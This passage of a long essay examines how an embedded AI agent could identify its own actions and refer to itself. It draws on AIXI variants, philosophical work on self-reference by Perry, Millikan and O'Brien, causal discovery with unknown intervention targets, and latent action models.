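An agent that follows evidential decision theory uses the first figure and may leave the kitten alone to avoid the bad news. An agent that follows causal decision theory uses the second figure and pets the kitten, since petting doesn't cause the parasite. The causal agent does better in this problem, but the evidential agent does better in others, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

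Their model also requires every action to have a nonzero probability, which avoids the division by zero that Emmy faced over the ten-dollar bill. Everitt and colleagues concede that their agents are not "fully physicalistic", because the modelled environment doesn't contain the agent's own decision procedure. If the agent plays against a copy of itself, both will make the same choice, but the causal graph omits this connection because neither choice causes the other.

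The most direct change to AIXI itself is Wyeth and Hutter's "joint AIXI", which uses one distribution to predict the whole series of actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂…. It treats its actions as products of the same laws as its percepts, so its actions change the weights of its hypotheses. If two equally weighted programs predicted the action just taken with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, joint AIXI gives the first nine times the weight of the second before any percept arrives. Ordinary AIXI would still weight them equally.

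To see whether joint AIXI can still learn, Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that echoes each action, returning 1 for 1 and 0 for 0. They show that for some endless series of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct echoes falls towards zero. A predictor that gave each echo a probability of 0.9 would show the same decline, since 0.9^100 is about 0.00003. This can't happen with ordinary AIXI. If the echo program is 10 bits long, ordinary AIXI gives the correct run a weight of at least 2^−10, or 1/1,024, however long the run lasts.

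No computer program could generate the damaging series of actions, which are chosen as if by an opponent who knew joint AIXI's predictions and wanted to spoil them. Joint AIXI might never produce such a series itself, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well when choosing its own actions.

Wyeth and Hutter also found that normalizing the original distribution partly fixes the problem. Its probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing symbols. Normalization rescales them to add up to 1, so if the next symbol has probability 0.6 of being 0 and 0.2 of being 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. Joint AIXI's predictions then converge on the correct percepts in every deterministic, computable environment, whatever the actions. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but nobody has proved it either way.

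### Evidence from one's own choices

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and build their theory, MUPI, around self-prediction. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that describes the agent together with its surroundings, including any other agents. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and it learns about itself as it learns about everything else.

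For this learning to succeed, the agent's hypotheses must include the true universe, a condition known as a grain of truth. Ordinary AIXI can't meet this condition in a world that contains another AIXI, because no computable program behaves like AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. The hypotheses can then include universes that contain agents as powerful as the agent itself.

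MUPI agents deliberately treat their own actions as evidence, which Ortega and colleagues warned against. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that expects its twin to match its choice with probability q expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so cooperating is better if q is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. A MUPI agent can have a q this high because its prior gives more probability to universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs.

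The two positions are compatible. The model with the boxes went wrong because it applied a correlation between the expert's choices and the prize to choices that had no connection with the prize. The correlation between the twins does hold for the agent's own choices. An agent can safely use its action as evidence if its model of whoever takes the action is a model of itself. This makes it even more important that the output label is attached to the right symbols.

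### What still marks the actions

None of these frameworks leaves the agent to discover which symbols are its actions.

| Framework | Does the agent's model predict its actions? | What marks the actions |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | They are a separate input to every program |
| The model of Everitt and colleagues | Yes, partly from a hidden state | They have their own nodes in the causal graph |
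| Joint AIXI (Wyeth and Hutter) | Yes, together with the percepts | They occupy the odd places in the series |
| MUPI (Meulemans and colleagues) | Yes, together with the percepts | Each universe combines the agent's policy with an environment |

Joint AIXI's distribution treats a 1 in an odd place and a 1 in an even place as symbols of the same kind, but the label remains in its decision rule, which maximises over the odd places and sums over the even ones. If the series were shifted by one symbol, joint AIXI would try to choose its percepts.

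Orseau and Ring proposed a more radical model in 2012, which Wyeth and Hutter describe briefly. In its most extreme form, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they suspect that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which they set aside as a still larger departure from AIXI, also does without a fixed boundary.)

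The built-in interface does give the designer a working agent. AIXI can compare options, learn from the results and keep R1 off the ramp without ever needing a thought about itself. This counts against premise 3 when "know" has the weak sense required in the case of the two lights.

But the control description was supposed to pick out something in the agent's world model, and AIXI's rule returns only an action. To find out which robot AIXI drives, an engineer would have to find the line in p₁ that uses the incoming symbol. In a less tidy program, that symbol might affect hundreds of variables, none of which corresponds to a robot. An output-side bridge would give the agent an explicit answer by linking "forward" to the voltage on R1's drive wire.

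A commenter called laofmoonster objected under Bensinger's essay that nothing in a bridge hypothesis indicates that one end of it has a "self". The bridge links a symbol to a voltage, and an engineer could write down the same link for a machine she was studying. The bridge is the agent's own because the agent's decision procedure sends the symbol, which is a fact about the wiring and not part of the hypothesis.

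## The reply that self-reference needs no identification

Some philosophers think the way an agent is built can make one of its thoughts refer to that agent, so the agent never has to identify anything as itself. A car's fuel gauge shows how this could work. A float in the tank moves the needle, so the gauge measures the fuel in whichever car's tank it is connected to. Nothing on the gauge specifies which car that is, and if a mechanic connects it to another car's tank, it measures that car's fuel instead.

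An inner "I" would also need connections to action. Suppose the warehouse program has an entry, "@", whose contents affect which commands it sends. If the program stores "on the edge of a ramp" under "@", it holds back the drive command. Its drive commands go to R1, so "@" stands for R1, even if the program has never worked out which robot it drives.

On this view the control description is still true of R1, and an engineer can use it to state what "@" refers to, but the program doesn't have to apply it. The circularity objection is about an agent that must apply the description to its world model before "I" refers to anything. Defenders of this reply can agree that such an agent would reason in a circle. They can also agree with Shoemaker that some self-knowledge rests on no identification, and they offer an explanation of how that is possible.

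### What fixes the referent and what the agent knows

Suppose the program has learned that it drives R1 and has stored "@ is R1". A technician then swaps the two robots' radio receivers. Now "@" stands for R2, because the commands it influences go to R2. The program has not changed, but its belief "@ is R1" has become false.

"@" stands for R2 because of the route from the program's decisions to R2's wheels. How the program could find this out is a separate question, and the answer is by experiment. If "@" referred to nothing until the program found out, the program's belief "@ is R1" could not be false in the morning.

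Perry (2007), in *"Borges and I" and "I"*, describes a person in a similar position, George H., who is in hospital after a battle and has lost his memory. When he reads that George H. was born in Brooklyn, he learns something about a person who is in fact himself, but we wouldn't say he learns something about himself. Yet when he is hungry and notices a peanut butter sandwich, he knows he is the person it is in front of. He can reach for it without first finding out his name.

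### Perry's self-notion

Perry explains George's ability with what he calls notions, which are like mental files. Each file collects information about one thing and prompts actions towards it. According to *Self-notions*, some files are for whatever stands in a certain relation to the thinker. For example, George gets information about whatever is in front of him by looking ahead, and that same thing affects whether he succeeds when he reaches forward. He can keep a file for it without knowing what it is.

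Being identical to the thinker is another such relation, and its file is the self-notion. The self-notion collects information that arrives in "normally self-informative" ways, which normally provide facts about whoever uses them, and it prompts "normally self-effecting" actions, which normally affect whoever performs them. In Perry's (2023) example, Elwood learns through his internal senses that he is hungry. Sight gives him information about other things, such as a nurse with a tray of food, but also about himself, since he can see that the tray is in front of him.

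Perry's supermarket example fits this account. He had a file on the shopper with the torn sack, which he filled by following a trail of sugar on the floor, normally a way to learn about somebody else. That file led him to look for the shopper, but he looked in his own cart only when he connected the file to his self-notion.

The word "self" in "self-informative" does not make the account circular again, because it does not have Castañeda's star. A biologist could establish that a beetle's joint sensors normally carry information about that beetle, and this could be true without the beetle thinking about itself. The word "normally" also allows for mistakes. If a surgeon connected Elwood's nerves to another patient's stomach, Elwood would mistake that patient's hunger for his own.

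Perry also allows for agents that have no self-notion. In *Myself and "I"* (1998), he distinguishes "agent-relative knowledge", which is knowledge from a particular agent's perspective, from kinds of knowledge that represent the agent. An animal that sees food ahead and moves forward could have agent-relative knowledge without any idea of itself.

### Millikan's inner name

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, revised from a 1990 essay, Millikan (2021) agrees that thoughts about oneself have a special role in action but denies that they contain an indexical. Her reason, which bears directly on the regress, is that an indexical is useful only to a reader who can identify its referent in some other way. If you receive a postcard that reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome", you can't tell from the word "I" who is leaving. You have to find out who wrote the card, which is why your friend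 Alvin signed it.

If thoughts contained an "I" of this kind, a thinker would have to check whose head a thought was in before she knew whom it was about. Millikan thinks nobody does this, because thoughts, unlike postcards, are not sent from one person to another. She writes "@RM" for the inner term by which she, Ruth Millikan, thinks of herself. Unlike her other ways of thinking of Ruth Millikan, "@RM" is linked to her abilities, since she knows how to directly move the person it stands for. If she had amnesia, she could read about Ruth Millikan without connecting what she read to "@RM".

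The 2021 version treats "@RM" as a name only provisionally. Millikan calls that view "probably still incorrect" because she suspects that intentions usually don't represent the self at all. A person who thinks "And now to bed" does not mention who is going to bed. Similarly, a honeybee's dance indicates the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun, but no part of the dance stands for the hive or the sun, so a bee could not change one element to give a direction relative to the moon. My intentions guide only my actions, so they don't need an element that specifies whose actions they guide. If Millikan is right, a person can perform simple actions without an inner "I", and so without identifying what it refers to.

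Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that explanations of action need a special first-person attitude. They defend "impersonal action rationalizations", which explain what somebody does without mentioning any indexical attitude. They go further than Millikan, who accepts that something in the agent must play the special role.

Speaking means putting words in the mouth of the body one controls. Millikan also asks whether somebody could be so deluded about which body that is that she says "I was born in Philadelphia" and expects the words to come out of another person's mouth. Millikan treats this as a question about which kinds of brain damage are possible. If such a person existed, her "I" would still refer to her, although she would be badly wrong about which body she was.

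### O'Brien and the awareness of acting

Lucy O'Brien, in her 2007 book *Self-Knowing Agents*, thinks that reference by role, which follows the rule that "I" refers to whoever produces it, is not enough. *Agency and First-Person Reference* (Kapitan 2012) explains her reason with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. When the god on the tallest mountain says "I throw down manna", the rule makes his "I" refer to him. He knows that the god on the tallest mountain is referring to himself, but he may still not realise that he is that god.

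O'Brien adds what she calls agent's awareness, an awareness of one's own actions that doesn't come from perceiving them and doesn't require the ability to think "I". She thinks agents have it when they act directly on the basis of considering what they could do. Suppose someone believes P and that P implies Q, but also believes that Q is false. She notices the conflict, drops the belief that Q is false and accepts Q. She need never think "I believe P", but O'Brien holds that she is aware of changing her mind and is entitled to regard the change as her own doing. If she also understands that "I" refers to whoever uses it, she can use the word and know that she is referring to herself.

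Perry and Millikan do not require this awareness. Perry's self-notion needs the right kinds of information coming in and action going out, and Millikan's "@RM" needs a connection to abilities. A program with no awareness of anything could meet either requirement. O'Brien requires awareness because she wants to explain what changes when Oedipus realises that *he* is the killer he has been looking for, and she thinks a systematic link between a thought and its thinker does not explain this.

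Her critics argue that this awareness makes the account circular again. Kapitan argues that when he deliberates about whether to cycle or drive to his office, the options he considers are "*myself* to go by bicycle" and "*myself* to go by car", not just "cycling" and "driving", which anyone might do. If "myself" is a first-person thought, O'Brien has explained first-person thought by assuming it. If it stands for something more primitive, the deliberating agent was already aware of the options as her own, and deliberation doesn't explain how she became aware of them that way.

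Debus (2015), in *Self-Knowing Agents, by Lucy O'Brien*, finds an ambiguity in the same place. The claim that an agent considers "actions for her" may mean that she considers actions that are in fact open to her, or that she considers actions she thinks of as open to herself. O'Brien's premises support the first reading, but only the second would make the agent aware of the action as hers.

The ambiguity harms O'Brien's argument but not the versions that don't appeal to awareness. Perry and Millikan need only say that a thought refers to the agent because it guides actions that are in fact the agent's. But they then have no explanation of why an agent whose thoughts refer in this way should be conscious of herself.

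In *Agency and the First Person*, O'Brien meets the challenge another way. She agrees with Anscombe that adding a separate piece of knowledge to ordinary self-reference is either not enough or circular. She looks instead for an act whose agent becomes its object just by performing it. Every bodily action does this in a basic way, since someone who jumps is also the thing that rises. Using "I" with understanding is an act of the form "x refers to x", in which the agent fills both places.

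This avoids one identification, but the speaker must still understand the form of her act. Kapitan thinks a rule about who produces "I" helps hearers rather than speakers. If I say "I will bring you a beer", you use the rule to work out who will bring it. I don't use it, because I had the thought before I spoke. To solve the problem, Kapitan gives up the claim that self-reference needs no identification. He thinks we identify ourselves as whatever experiences the world from the point where our perspective begins.

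### A parallel from the theory of causes

Peter Menzies and Huw Price faced a similar charge of circularity in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993). They explained the concept of a cause through our ability to bring things about. Critics objected that bringing something about is causing it, so nobody could understand the explanation without already having the concept of a cause.

Menzies and Price replied by comparing causes to colours. You can teach a child what looks red by showing her red things, without using any other colour word. They claimed that we learn what bringing something about is in the same way, through "direct experience of acting as agents". From an early age we do one thing and thereby achieve another, and this acquaints us with bringing things about before we have any causal concept. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) explains that "experience"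 here means having done something rather than having watched it, as when a job requires teaching experience.

Price now prefers another answer. He wants to explain how people came to use causal words, and he sees no harm in a theorist describing their behaviour in causal terms as long as the people themselves did not need those terms to start. Gijsbers and de Bruin, in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, also treat circularity as a question about how people first acquire causal knowledge. The philosopher James Woodward analyses causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. Gijsbers and de Bruin accept that this could be correct, but they say it leaves that first step mysterious, and they too appeal to agency to explain it.

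Price's answer carries over quite easily to "I". A theorist can describe an agent as sending signals that move its own body, but the agent can send them without describing itself that way. This answers the objection about capacity, because the ability that comes first is the ability to act, which does not require thinking of oneself.

The appeal to examples carries over less well. A child who learns "red" from samples also sees things that are not red, but a child who learns from acting has only her own actions as samples, because she cannot perform anybody else's. Acting therefore doesn't teach her the difference between "mine" and "yours". This doesn't matter for the concept of a cause, which applies equally to everyone's actions. But to learn the difference between "mine" and "yours", she must also notice movements she did not produce, which requires some way of telling them apart from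 her own.

Price also admits that the original reply would not satisfy someone who asked what causation is made of, because agency is itself a case of causation. He compares explaining causation in terms of agency to making bricks out of a special kind of brick. Likewise, only facts about how the agent works, not its experience of acting, can explain what makes a signal the agent's own.

### A robot that does not subtract itself

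An agent can even cope with the effects of its own movements without working out which they are. Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli*, simulated a round robot with two wheels and two light sensors, whose task was to reach a light and stay near it. Running a motor disturbed the sensor on the same side. Half of each sensor's reading came from the light and half from this disturbance:

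reading = 0.5 × light + 0.5 × disturbance

A network of ten artificial neurons controlled the motors. Garner and Egbert improved it by simulated evolution, repeatedly replacing the worse of two networks with a slightly altered copy of the better one. The best networks did something other than predict the disturbance and subtract it, the method that the theory of efference copies suggests. They could have evolved that method, since they had access to their own motor signals.

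In one experiment, the disturbance was close to zero below half power and close to its maximum of 1 above it. With m for the motor's power, from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward), it was

1 / (1 + e^(−50(|m| − 0.5))).

The networks began as copies of an ancestor that had evolved without any disturbance and typically ran its left motor at −0.82. At that power the disturbance is almost exactly 1. The best network that evolved from this ancestor ran the left motor at about −0.38, where the disturbance is about 0.002. The robot moved more slowly but could see the light with its left sensor. For some positions of the light, it circled with that sensor towards the light and ran its right motor hard, disturbing only the sensor that faced away.

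In another experiment the disturbance was m², so the robot could not move without causing some. The best network made its strongest bursts of right motor power coincide with flashes of light on the right sensor, so the disturbance strengthened the signal from the light. This network came to depend on the disturbance. When Garner and Egbert removed the disturbance, the robot got close to the light from only two of twelve test positions. In a third experiment the disturbance kept oscillating whatever the motors did, and the best network distinguished the light from the disturbance because the light's effect changed much more slowly.

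The simulation supports the claim that behaviour can suit an agent's own body without a representation of which inputs the agent caused, but it doesn't show that animals work this way. Garner and Egbert analysed the fittest network from each experiment. These networks descended from an ancestor that could already find the light, which may have favoured small changes in behaviour over a new mechanism for prediction. Garner and Egbert grant that the task is not "representation-hungry", since the robot doesn't have to reason about things that are absent or might have happened.

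This limits what the robot can illustrate. Nothing in its network functions as "@", so nothing in it refers to the robot, correctly or incorrectly. The robot resembles Millikan's bees and Perry's agents that have no idea of self.

### Connecting "I" to the model

Planning is more demanding, because the warehouse program has to work out what would happen if it sent "forward". Its model contains R1 and R2 and records that R1 is on the edge of a ramp, but this affects the program's choice only if the program connects "@" to R1. An objector can argue that in making this connection the program recognises R1 as itself, which is the identification the reply was supposed to avoid.

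This rejoinder is a reconstruction, and the closest published version is a question in Howell's review of O'Brien's *Self-Knowing Agents*. A decision theorist can evaluate possible actions without considering them as possibilities for herself. Howell asks what makes something a possibility for *my* action rather than just a possibility for action, and he finds no answer in O'Brien's account.

The program could make the connection by running the headlamp test that AIXI used, but with less reliable equipment. It starts with even odds between "@ is R1" and "@ is R2". Its signal works nine times in ten, and the headlamp of the robot it does not drive has a one in twenty chance of flashing on its own at that moment. R2's headlamp flashes and R1's stays dark. If @ is R2, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If @ is R1, the signal must have failed and R2's headlamp must have flashed on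 its own, which has probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The odds are now 171 to 1 in favour of "@ is R2".

With the rewards from the AIXI example, 1 for driving R2 forward and −10 for driving R1 off the ramp, the expected value of "forward" rises from −4.5 to

(171 × 1 − 1 × 10) / 172 ≈ 0.94,

so the program drives. It learned which robot "@" stands for in the way it could learn which switch works a light. It needed a record of the signal it sent and some knowledge of headlamps, but it did not need a prior belief about which robot it was.

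The objector might insist that the program must also know "@ is me". But suppose an engineer adds a second entry, "me". If "me" has no influence on the program's commands, learning "@ is me" will not change what the program does. If "me" influences them in the way "@" does, the program has two names for the same thing. Either way, the new belief provides nothing that "@" lacked, so the regress does not start again. Premise 3 may even be true of this program, since "@" refers to R1 or R2 before the program learns which. But that reference did not come from an identification.

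The learning can fail for ordinary reasons. If the program records another machine's signals under "@", it will draw the wrong conclusion. If its model represents the two robots as one moving object, there is no separate entry for "@" to match, and the program must first improve the model.

A defender can answer Howell's question in the same terms. Suppose an engineer asks the program to calculate what would happen if somebody else drove R1 forward. The program runs the same simulation it would run for its own decision, but prints the result on a screen. When it is deciding for itself, it uses the result to choose which command to send. That use makes the calculation about a possibility for the program's own action rather than a mere possibility.

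An example in Howell's review makes this answer harder to state. Considering problems in decision theory has sometimes made him scratch his head. His evaluation of the options caused the movement, but scratching was not one of the options he was choosing between. The defender must therefore say that the evaluation has to select the action, not merely cause it. In the warehouse program, an engineer can point to the step that does this, which compares the options and sends the best one. For people, Howell thinks the selection must also be conscious, and he suspects that consciousness, not agency, makes a deliberation recognisably one's own.

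## What can be learned when no signal is marked as one's own output

To find out which robot it drove, the warehouse program compared two headlamps with a record of the signal it had sent. Every agent that learned what it controls had such a record, or background knowledge that served the same purpose. An objector says that something other than learning must first mark which signals are the agent's own. A defender of the control description may hope that the agent can learn this from data too.

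How much an agent can learn from its data depends on how the data is labelled at the start. Suppose the program keeps a log of the warehouse, with a row for each second and columns for voltages, wheel speeds and switch positions. In the most helpful version, one column is headed "my command". In a less helpful version, that column is missing, but each row is marked "active" or "idle", which shows when the program was acting but not what it did. The least helpful version has no headings or marks.

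### A record of commands and their timing

With its commands and their times, an agent can usually work out what each command does, as the case of the two lights showed. Ay and Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, worked out the limit of what such an agent can discover about its world. ("Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect.)

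They divide everything into the world, the agent's sensors, its memory and its actuators, which act on the world. Two states of the world are equivalent for the agent if every possible sequence of actions would lead to the same probabilities of sensor readings from either state. The agent can tell apart only states that are not equivalent. For example, suppose R1's only sensor is a bumper that registers contact. An empty aisle and an aisle with a crate at the far end give the same reading at first, but different readings once R1 has driven far enough to reach the crate, so R1 can find out whether the crate is there. It can't find out the crate's colour, because the colour wouldn't affect the bumper's readings whatever R1 did.

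An agent that knows the probability of every sensor reading may still be unable to distinguish some states of the world. In one of Ay and Löhr's examples, an agent that can only watch sees a 0 or a 1 at each step. State 1 shows either digit with equal probability, then is equally likely to change to state 2, which always shows 0, or state 3, which always shows 1. Both lead to state 4, which lasts forever and shows a random digit each time. Whether the world starts in state 1 or state 4, the agent sees what looks like a series of fair coin tosses. It therefore can't distinguish the two states, although somebody who knew how the world worked could. Ay and Löhr also prove that, under some continuity conditions, there is always a model of the world that uses only the agent's own distinctions and still predicts its sensor readings perfectly. An agent with such a model would never discover from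 its readings that the model was wrong.

These results take the agent's sensors and actuators as given. The definition of equivalence refers to every sequence of actions, so it can't be applied until someone has specified which variables are actions. When Ay and Löhr consider two agents in one world, each agent's outside world includes the other's sensors, memory and actuators. The same voltage is then an action in one agent's analysis and part of the outside world in the other's. The mathematics is equally valid for both analyses, so an agent can't use it to decide which one is about itself.

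### A mark for when, but not for what

Biologists who edit genes have data like the log with "active" and "idle" rows. They know which cells they treated, but the treatment sometimes alters genes other than the intended one. In *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*, Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019) developed a method for working out from such data which variables affect which, a task known as causal discovery.

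Researchers call each set of data collected under the same conditions a regime, so the active rows form one regime and the idle rows another. The method assumes that an intervention changes how its target behaves given the target's causes, and leaves every other variable responding to its causes as before. A graph with two variables is enough to show how this reveals the target:

drive voltage → wheel speed

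Suppose the voltage is either high or low and the wheel is either fast or slow. The wheel is fast in 90% of high-voltage rows and 10% of low-voltage rows, whether or not the program is active. When active, the program raises the share of high-voltage rows from 50% to 80%.

| Probability | Idle rows | Active rows |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage is high | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Wheel is fast | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Wheel is fast, given high voltage | 0.90 | 0.90 |
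| Voltage is high, given a fast wheel | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Both the voltage and the wheel behave differently in the active rows, so either might be the target. But the wheel's difference disappears among rows with the same voltage, so the wheel is responding to the voltage as it always did. The voltage's difference remains among rows with the same wheel speed. The program is therefore acting on the voltage. In general, Squires and colleagues count a variable as a target if its probabilities differ between regimes no matter which other variables one holds fixed. The comparison also shows that the arrow runs from voltage to wheel speed. If it ran the other way, acting on the voltage alone could not have changed the wheel.

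The method fails if the effects of an intervention cancel out. Squires and colleagues give an example in which a second variable equals the first plus random noise, each with a variance of 1, so the second has a variance of 2. An intervention then halves the first variable's influence and raises the noise variance to 1.75. The second variable's total variance is 0.25 + 1.75, which is still 2, so the method does not identify it as the target. A graph with the arrow reversed and the first variable as the target fits the data equally well. Squires and colleagues therefore assume that no such coincidence occurs, and prove that one can then learn as much about the causal structure from the data as if the targets were known. Without an assumption of this kind, not knowing the target can matter, and *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets* (2016) describes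 a structure that one can identify only by knowing the target.

They also assume that some of the data come from a period known to be free of interventions. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (2020) makes the same assumption to prove that another method recovers the unknown targets exactly. In the warehouse, the idle rows provide this baseline. If the program could only sort its rows into groups A and B, it could discover that the voltage behaved differently in each, but not which group it had been acting in.

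The program also needs a log with a column for each variable. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) considers the harder case where the causal variables are hidden and the data mix them, as the pixels of a video mix the positions of many objects. If the intervention targets are also unknown, models that fit the data equally well can differ completely in which variables the interventions changed.

A mark on each row showing whether the program was active contains much less information than a record of its commands, but it can be enough for the program to find the voltage it sets. However, the program now relies on the mark, instead of an output label, to identify that voltage as its own. If "active" meant that a technician was at the controls, the same calculation would find the technician's target. The program could also try to divide the rows into regimes itself, by detecting that the voltage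 began to behave differently at two o'clock. This would show that something had started to affect the voltage, but not whether the cause was the program, a technician or a fault.

### A stream with no marks

Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video of a television whose channel changes from time to time. The set may be faulty, or somebody out of view may be using a remote control. Schur proves that observations of one person's behaviour can't in general show what the person's actions were or what their effects were.

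A small example proves this. Suppose the next picture on a television is equally likely to show channel 1 or channel 2. An unseen viewer might be pressing two buttons equally often, with each button always bringing up its own channel. Or each button might bring up its own channel three times in four and the other channel otherwise. Channel 1 would still appear with probability ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½. The probabilities would also be the same if the buttons did nothing and the television changed channels at random.

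Schur then adds a tag to each recording that identifies the viewer. If viewers can affect the set only through their actions, those actions must explain why the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others. With sufficiently varied viewers, the data determine what each action does and how often each viewer takes it. For two possible actions, Schur's condition requires one viewer who always takes the first and another who always takes the second. If Ann always presses the button and her channel changes in 80% of minutes, while Bob never presses it and his channel changes in 10%, these figures are the rates of change with and without pressing. If both press only some of the time, and the observed figures are 50% and 20%, Schur's method would attribute 50% to pressing and 20% to not pressing, because it uses the least extreme effects that fit the data. This understates the button's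 effect.

At best, the method recovers actions without their names. It can find that there are two actions and what each does, but it needs a few labelled examples to tell which is "press". The tag resembles the mark on the program's active rows in that it shows that a different viewer was acting, but not what that viewer did. An observer whose own behaviour was among the recordings would still have to find out whether it was Ann or Bob.

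### Latent action models

Robots could learn from the vast number of videos online if somebody filled in the actions, which the videos don't record. A latent action model is designed to infer these unobserved ("latent") actions automatically. One neural network takes two successive frames and produces a short code. A second network predicts the later frame from only the earlier frame and the code. The two are trained together to make the prediction as accurate as possible. If the code is too short to hold a whole frame, it has to summarise what changed. In a video game where only the player's figure moves, the shortest useful summary is the button the player pressed.

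Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, proves that a version of this training must recover the actions if four conditions hold:

- The result of each action varies smoothly with the situation.
- Different actions always have different results.
- The situations in which somebody takes a given action form one connected range.
- For any two actions, there is some situation in which either might occur.

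Each code then stands for the same action everywhere, though which code stands for which action is arbitrary. Without the condition about connected ranges, code 1 could mean "left" in one part of the game and "right" in another. The method learns nothing from a player who always does the same thing in the same situation, because the second network can predict the next frame without any code. The agent that always obeyed its cue had a similar problem, since its action never varied independently of what it saw.

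The theorem avoids the television problem by assuming that the situation and the action together determine the next frame exactly. A faulty television or a passer-by in the background would break that assumption. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified, linear model and finds that it behaves much like principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which data vary most. Suppose a robot arm's movements have a variance of 1, a passer-by's have a variance of 4, and the code is a single number. A code for the arm leaves an average squared error of 4, whereas a code for the passer-by leaves 1, so training will favour the passer-by.

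The second network must predict where the passer-by will be, and only the code can carry that information. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) extended the linear analysis and proved that if such outside changes vary in every direction, even perfectly successful training will produce codes that contain some of them. They also tested a full-sized model on videos of robot arms, using edited copies in which a different robot made the same movements. The model produced a code from a first frame with robot A and a second frame with robot B. If the code had contained only the action, the second network would have predicted robot A in its new position. The predicted frame looked like robot B instead, so the code had carried the appearance of the later frame as well as the movement.

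### How much labelling restores performance

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured how much movement the agent doesn't cause impairs latent action learning. They trained models on recordings of four simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a humanoid, with moving background videos and a shaking camera. A score of 1 meant performing as well as a program that learned by imitation with every action labelled. Without labels in the first stage of training, even their improved model did only slightly better than a program that learned by imitation from just the few available labels. When they used true actions for about 2.5% of the data in that stage, performance improved by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 0.44. The other latent action models received the same labels after that stage, to translate their codes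 into motor commands.

In another test, they trained on three of the bodies and used labels only from the fourth. This worked no better than imitating the fourth body's labelled recordings alone. So with distractors present, what the model had learned from other bodies' actions helped little in controlling a new one.

*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) compared action labels with masks that show which pixels belong to the agent. Its method rewards accurate prediction only inside the mask. The table gives average scores on two sets of simulated tasks, scaled so that the expert who made the recordings scores 1.

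| Extra information in the first stage of training | Control Suite, plain | Control Suite, distractors | Meta-World, plain | Meta-World, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 128,000 true actions | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Exact mask of the agent | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The mask needed no action labels at this stage, and on Meta-World it helped at least as much as the labels did. With masks from ordinary image software, the Control Suite score with distractors was 0.36, almost as good as with the simulator's exact masks. But that software needs a box around the agent in the first frame, so something outside the model has already indicated which moving thing is the agent. Fechner and colleagues note that different masks could in principle produce separate series of actions from the same video. In a video of the warehouse, the choice of box would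 determine whether the model recovered R1's actions or R2's.

### Somebody's action, but whose?

Engineers decide what counts as an action in these studies even when they provide no labels. Lee and colleagues mention that models trained on first-person video tend to encode camera movement. The researchers treat this as noise because it misleads a robot learning to handle objects. But a person wearing the camera on her head moves it by turning her head, which is also an action.

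A model can also recover actions perfectly without any of them being its own. *GeoLAM* (2026) describes a system that learns its codes only from videos of people, so the codes represent changes that people made. The part that produces the codes then stays fixed while a robot's control program trains on demonstrations with recorded robot actions, which connect the codes to the robot's motors.

A simple argument shows that better analysis of the same data would not help. Suppose R1 and R2 each have their own computer, running the same program, and both computers receive the same unmarked log. Column 3 contains R1's commands and column 8 contains R2's. Each program has to name the column with its own commands. If the program answers "column 3", it is right on R1 and wrong on R2. If it answers at random, choosing column 3 with probability p, it is right on R1 with probability p and on R2 with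 probability at most 1 − p. The average is at most

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½.

This holds however long the log is, even if the program has worked out every causal relationship in the warehouse. The program still lacks information that reaches one computer but not the other.

### A test with shuffled lines

An experiment could measure how much of this private information an agent needs. Suppose a learner has twenty unlabelled lines. Five carry its own outputs, five carry readings from its sensors, five carry the outputs of a second machine that runs the same program with different random numbers, and five replay a recording of an earlier run. The experimenter shuffles the lines before every trial so that neither the designer nor earlier training can fix the answer in advance. The learner must pick the five lines that carry its own outputs. By guessing, it would get 1.25 of them right on average.

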